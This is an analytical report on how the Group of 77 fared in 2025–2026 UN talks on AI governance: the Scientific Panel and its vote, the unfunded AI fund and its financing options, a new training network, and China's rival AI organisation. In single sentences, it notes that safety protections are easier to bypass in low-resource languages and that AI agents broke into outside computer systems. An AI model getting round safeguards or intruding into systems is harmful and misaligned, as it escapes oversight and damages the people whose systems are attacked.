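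A match in this table does not prove that the Group caused the result. The co-facilitators' paper of 28 February included geographical balance, which is a routine requirement for UN bodies. The selection committee disappeared after the Group rejected it, returned in another form, and was finally dropped in the same draft as the plenary. The failures are easier to interpret, because on the Panel's structure the Group asked for something specific, nearly got it in Rev1 and then lost it.

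Oweke has written the fullest account by a negotiator, and in it he explains that loss. He writes that developing countries wanted governments to have a "tenuous link" to the Panel and more involvement in nominations, and that the Global North "fervently opposed any channel for potential government influence". He seems to understate what developing countries wanted, since the Group had asked for a plenary and an elected bureau, but he has little reason to invent a defeat for his own side. He adds that governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague resolution "out of political expediency". As a result, the Panel's members have to write their own rules of procedure, whereas at the IPCC a plenary writes them.

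Developing and developed countries agreed on other points. Oweke reports wide support for protecting the Panel from large technology companies, although four of its 40 members work mainly for American ones. Governments also did not want the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat alone. The zero draft had named that office and two UN agencies, and the co-facilitators removed all three in Rev2.

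Kenyan officials gave their country more credit. In *Kenya plays lead role in landmark UN deal on AI governance* (Mwaniki, 2025), Kenya's ambassador, Ekitela Lokaale, described a "bridge-building role" and thanked ambassadors from all regions for stepping in to end stalemates, but he did not link Kenya to any particular clause. The European Union was also satisfied. Its speaker said the bloc had consistently prioritised the Panel's scientific independence and a multistakeholder Dialogue, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. On structure, the resolution is closer to the EU's priorities than to the Group's.

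### The vote on the 40 members

The Secretary-General chose his 40 nominees from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* (2026). Such appointments usually go through without a vote, but on 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote and called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 as its Chair, supported the list, acknowledged the effort to achieve a broad geographical spread, and regretted the call for a vote.

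The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) lists the United States and Paraguay as voting against, and Tunisia and Ukraine as abstaining. Paraguay and Tunisia belong to the Group. Ukraine said it objected to the Russian expert, but the UN's summary includes no explanation from Paraguay or Tunisia.

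Another 72 states did not vote. Only about 60 UN members are outside the Group, and some 40 of those had joined the European Union's statement welcoming the Panel. If those 40 voted in line with that statement, most of the 72 must be members of the Group. Not voting is weak evidence of disagreement, since small missions often miss votes and states that are far behind on their UN dues lose their right to vote. But the Group's common position did not get all of its members to vote.

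Nearly half of the Panel comes from developing regions, according to the United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026). That is less than the Group's share of UN members, about 70 per cent, and less than the 60 per cent of advisory seats that the zero draft would have given the three mainly developing regions. But developing countries have a far larger share of the Panel than of the AI field. Africa, for example, accounts for around 2 per cent of global AI research, according to the same document. The experts listed in IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) come from countries including Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa, Uganda, Iran, Pakistan and Saint Kitts and Nevis. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

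These counts go by nationality, and members do not always work in their home countries. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists Joyce Nakatumba Nabende of Uganda as head of a laboratory at Makerere University in Kampala, and Bilal Mateen of Pakistan as chief AI officer at PATH, a health organisation headquartered in Seattle.

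## Has the Group obtained the money, technology and training it asks for?

The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77, said AI is "first and foremost, a development issue" for the Group. It wanted people to judge the Dialogue by whether more developing countries gain access to knowledge, infrastructure, financing, technology and partnerships. So far they have gained little of this through the UN. The Group's members have a new training network and a detailed proposal for an AI fund, but there is no public sign that anyone has paid into the fund, and no UN text obliges anyone to transfer AI technology to them.

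### What the Group wants, and where safety comes in

In Geneva the Group set out four priorities:

1. Capacity building as a permanent part of international cooperation, with support for universities, regulators and public administrations as well as training courses.
2. Action on the voluntary financing options that the Secretary-General, António Guterres, had proposed in 2025.
3. A Dialogue that leads to partnerships and technical help.
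4. Closer coordination between the Panel, the Dialogue and UN agencies.

The Group's July statement is softer than its requests earlier in the year. In January the Group called for financing, capacity building and technology transfer "in particular from developed to developing countries". In April it complained that the co-chairs' plan for the Dialogue did not mention the proposed Global Fund for AI. The July statement mentions neither the fund nor developed countries, and it asks for technology transfer without adding "on favourable terms". Perhaps the Group did not want to demand money at the opening of a meeting that companies and donors were attending.

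The Group has said less about safety in its statements. In February 2025 it suggested that the Panel study five topics under opportunities, two under governance and one under risks. The opportunity topics were specific, but the only risk topic was the vague "potential risks of emerging systems", which could cover anything from fraud to loss of control. Counting topics is a crude measure, both because that phrase is so broad and because the Group said its list was not complete. One of the opportunity topics, a survey of what AI can currently do, would also be useful to safety researchers.

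By July 2026 the Group was endorsing transparency, accountability, human oversight and safeguards against bias, on the condition that countries receive "concrete support" to apply them. It also cited the Panel's preliminary report, published at the Dialogue, as confirmation that computing power, data and expertise are highly concentrated. It did not mention the Panel's warning, reported in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026), that safeguards were failing to keep pace with AI's capabilities.

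The Group worries mostly about harm that its members can already see. In April it wanted the Dialogue to discuss the energy and water that data centres use, the mining of minerals for AI hardware, AI's effects on jobs, and the accountability of technology companies. The Assembly limited the Panel and the Dialogue to non-military AI. Many of the same states discuss autonomous weapons separately, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva and in the Assembly's disarmament committee.

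There is a good argument for tying safeguards to support, because a government without technical staff cannot test an AI system or enforce rules on it. The Panel's November 2026 brief on capacity building, summarised in the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, found that users can get round safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data. Countries can check for this with tests written by native speakers, so paying for local expertise can also improve safety. The argument is weaker for the most advanced systems, because companies in the United States and China build them and training regulators elsewhere does not make the systems themselves safer.

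Some members have gone further than the Group. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, while only five delegations had raised it four years before, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). In the months before the debate, AI agents had broken into outside computer systems. Barbados, a small island state and a member of the Group, hosted a summit on AI safety in November. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that participants urged support for an initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control. To widen access to computing power, they also proposed shared regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI.

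### A fund without donors

The idea of an AI fund comes from *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report to the Secretary-General by the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, an expert group. The experts wanted to "put a floor under the AI divide", so that every country would have a minimum of skills, data and computing power. The fund would distribute money from public and private donors, according to GZERO Media's *The UN unveils plan for AI*. The experts also proposed a network of training centres.

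Member states did not create the fund in the Compact. In paragraph 63, reproduced in ITU's *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity*, they asked the Secretary-General for "innovative voluntary financing options" and emphasised investment from the private sector and philanthropy. This already departed from the Group's position that the governments of developed countries should pay. In paragraph 67, member states called on governments to increase the share of development aid for digital projects, but they gave no figure.

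Guterres answered in July 2025 with the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). He sorted countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" to "AI developers". The fund would concentrate on the lowest two, where returns are too low to attract private investors. It would pay for basic skills, computing power, data, models that countries can adapt, and a national AI strategy. In 2024, 59 per cent of UN members and 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no such strategy.

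Guterres estimated that $1 billion to $3 billion could move a first set of countries up one tier in two to four years. The UN classes 92 countries as vulnerable because they are least developed, landlocked or small islands. If the fund divided the money equally among them, each would get roughly $11 million to $33 million. That is probably enough for training and rented computing power, but not for a large data centre.

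Governments and foundations would provide most of the money. Guterres also listed some less usual sources:

- **Donations on transactions.** A consortium of technology platforms would give 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of relevant transactions, and cryptocurrency exchanges could do something similar.
- **AI development bonds.** Donor governments would promise payments over many years, and investors would buy bonds backed by those promises, so that the money could be spent at once. Gavi, the vaccine alliance, raises money this way.
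- **Debt swaps.** A creditor would cancel debt if the debtor spent an equivalent amount on AI infrastructure and skills.
- **Loans alongside grants.** Development banks would lend to the same projects that the fund supported.

Each of these funding options has drawbacks. At the lower rate, companies would have to donate on $10 trillion of transactions to raise $1 billion. Guterres cites the precedent of a charge on airline tickets, which has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006 for Unitaid, a global health agency. But governments impose that charge on passengers, whereas a technology company could stop donating in any year. Bonds make money available sooner, but donors still have to pay the whole sum eventually. Debt swaps suit the many Group members close to debt distress, although a government that can barely service its debt may not have the equivalent sum to spend on AI. Loans would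 add to members' debt.

Private money could also bring back the dependence on suppliers that the Group's ministers had warned about. Guterres suggested that companies could offer their services cheaply in return for access to new markets and a supply of skilled workers. A ministry that trains its staff on one company's free tools may find it expensive to switch to another's. Guterres proposed independent technical review and a governing structure without "undue preponderance of commercial interests", but those rules would apply to the fund, and companies could still make offers directly to governments.

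The Group of 77 welcomed the proposals in September 2025, but what followed was mostly further appeals. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres was still calling for the fund, with a target of $3 billion, which he said was less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue (UN India, *UN Secretary-General's Remarks to the India AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*, 2026). In July the Group was asking for the financing options to be put into operation, ten months after the end of the Assembly session that was supposed to consider them. In November the Barbados summit again urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more.

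None of these speeches and statements names a donor to the fund or a sum paid into it. Guterres would have had good reason to announce any large contribution in New Delhi, where he was asking others to give. The UN's progress tracker, *Objective 5.9*, nevertheless marks the milestone on AI financing as "Completed", because the milestone was for Guterres to submit his report, which he did.

Announcements outside the UN have involved much larger sums. In early 2025 a Global AI Summit on Africa resolved to set up a $60 billion fund for the continent, and the European Union launched €200 billion of investment in AI and related projects. Guterres cautioned that the organisers of several such funds had not identified where the money would come from, and that many of the funds cover only one country or region. He calculated that even if the African fund reached all 54 countries on the continent,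 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere might still receive nothing from recent international announcements. The African summit's resolution is at best a pledge, so the $60 billion should not be counted as money the Group's members have obtained.

The Group's requests came when money was short. In October 2025 ministers of the Group of 77 (2025) noted "with alarm" that donors had cut or frozen funds for international cooperation. Tech Policy Press' *UN Reaches Consensus on AI* reported that the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which would help to run any new scheme, had secured only a handful of posts and depended heavily on voluntary funding. The 2025 resolution also makes a smaller promise, help with travel to the Dialogue, but in April 2026 the Group had to ask the co-chairs and the secretariat whether there had been any progress on it.

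### AI in the wider development texts

The Group also negotiates AI clauses in its older economic forums, which have produced more expressions of concern than offers of help. In October 2025 the Group's ministers adopted a declaration for a session of UNCTAD, the UN trade and development conference. They included one sentence on AI, asking for "ethical, equitable and inclusive development, access, and use", much as the Group's leaders had in Havana two years earlier. The ministers were firmer on technology in general, calling for faster transfer "on favourable terms" without the qualification "mutually agreed", which the Group had failed to keep out of the Compact. But this was the Group's own declaration, so it did not need the agreement of the countries that own the technology.

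The ministers also supported the Sevilla Commitment, the agreement from the UN's financing conference in Spain in mid-2025, in which governments set out to close a gap in development finance estimated at $4 trillion a year. The $3 billion target for AI is less than a tenth of one per cent of that. A few rich donors could provide this sum, but AI has to compete with debt relief, health and climate for the same budgets.

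Other governments accepted some of the Group's wording in the UN General Assembly's *Information and communications technologies for sustainable development* (2025), the yearly resolution on information technology from the Assembly's economic committee. In the preamble, adopted in December 2025, the Assembly noted "with concern" that digital divides, including those in AI, "continue to widen". It also recognised that developing countries struggle to keep pace and that AI could do harm in areas such as labour markets. This is close to the Group's own diagnosis, but a preamble only gives the reasons for a resolution and doesn't oblige anyone to provide anything.

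### The training that has arrived

The Group's members have gained the most in training. In Geneva on 5 July 2026, the day before the Dialogue opened, institutions from four continents founded a network of AI training centres. Fudan University's *联合国支持的人工智能能力发展网络正式成立* (2026) reported that the network covers 19 countries and organisations, and that the UN's digital office had promoted it. The signatories represented the African Union and countries including Brazil, Cambodia, Ethiopia, Guinea, India, Kenya, Senegal and Vietnam. Germany was the only Western donor country the university named among the signatories.

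The network closely follows the proposals in the 2024 expert report and in Guterres's report, so it is a result of the UN process. But so far it is mostly a plan. Its members intend to write courses together, widen access to open computing and data, and exchange researchers. Fudan's account gives no figures for budget, training places or computing power.

UN agencies also ran their own programmes before the network existed. The International Telecommunication Union, for example, runs an AI Skills Coalition with 50 partners, and the UN Development Programme assesses how ready countries are for AI. Guterres wrote that such programmes needed more money and better coordination.

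It is hard to tell how much difference the training makes. Guterres cited a German course for officials as a success, stating that over 87 per cent of graduates "have implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". He did not give the number of graduates, and an individual official does not normally implement a national strategy. The Group's members do not seem satisfied with courses alone, since the Group demands that capacity building move beyond "isolated training activities". Officials cannot do much with their training if their office has unreliable electricity and no computing budget.

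### China as partner and supplier

China played a large part in setting up the training network. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai led the preparations together with institutions from Senegal and India, and it took the lead on the interim secretariat and on drafting the rules. The university wrote that it had worked to bring "Chinese experience" into the network's design. People from the centre have taught at a capacity-building workshop and on a course on industrial AI for countries in China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme, and the centre has supported an AI summer school for the BRICS countries. These courses provide training and also introduce foreign officials to Chinese companies and Chinese ideas about regulation.

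China launched its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, on 16 July 2026, nine days after the Dialogue closed. In Shanghai, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes the new institution as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia among the founding signatories. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) adds Belarus, Brazil, Cuba, Serbia and Venezuela, and counts ten African and twelve Asian countries.

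Eight more countries had signed by the end of the month: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)). At least four of the 37 signatories (Belarus, Georgia, Russia and Serbia) do not belong to the Group, so at most about a quarter of the Group's members had joined by then. Yet *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body* (Zhao, 2026) reported that China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, had invited everyone in June. Lack of contact does not explain the low number, since the Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reported official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations at the AI conference that opened the day after the signing.

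Some governments may need longer to approve a treaty. But the Group had just told the Dialogue that the UN is "the most legitimate and inclusive forum" for cooperation on AI, and a separate organisation headquartered in Shanghai is hard to reconcile with that position. Guterres attended the signing, so he evidently did not regard it as hostile. Xinhua reported aims such as "beneficial, safe and fair" AI but no budget, so it is too early to count the organisation as a source of money or technology.

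China also benefits from how the Group divides responsibility. In their October 2025 declaration, the ministers called cooperation between North and South "the main channel for development assistance" and described cooperation among developing countries as "complementary to, and not a substitute for" it. China counts as part of the South, so the Group's demands for aid do not apply to it, even though it has one of the two strongest AI industries in the world. A small African country might well prefer the Group to ask China for money and technology too. But the Group also speaks for China, so such a request seems unlikely to appear in its texts.

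Campaigners are freer than the Group to criticise both the United States and China. CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* summarises a joint statement that these two networks of organisations from developing countries sent the Dialogue in July 2026. The networks wrote that "a handful of US and Chinese transnational corporations dominate global AI systems" and control more than 90 per cent of the world's AI data centre capacity. They wanted a publicly owned computing facility for researchers in developing countries, and a moratorium on selling AI systems that seriously threaten human rights. The Group has objected to technological monopolies since Havana, but without naming Chinese companies.

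Grouping the United States and China together hides a large difference between them. *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026) cites an analysis by the think tank RAND, which found that American language models received about 93 per cent of visits to the main platforms' websites in August 2025, and Chinese models about 6 per cent. Website visits don't include the use of models that people download and run on their own machines. Many Chinese models spread this way, so China's share of use is probably higher. Even so, most of the Group's members already depend on an American supplier, and a Chinese alternative gives them some bargaining power.

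China and the Group's other members both gain if poorer countries can buy chips and models without political conditions, but their interests are not the same. China wants customers and diplomatic support, while the other members want low prices, several suppliers and some ability to build systems themselves. Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026) reports that Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the Security Council in September 2026 that developing countries cannot be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". Her objection applies to Chinese models as much as to American ones.

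The United States has made China's offer look better by comparison. The Center on International Cooperation reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, used the same meeting to oppose letting talks between countries on AI turn into a system of global rules. His position offers little encouragement to governments that want help through an international body. The regional GPU pools proposed in Barbados would give countries a third option, computing power they control together, but they would still have to buy the chips from American or Chinese companies.
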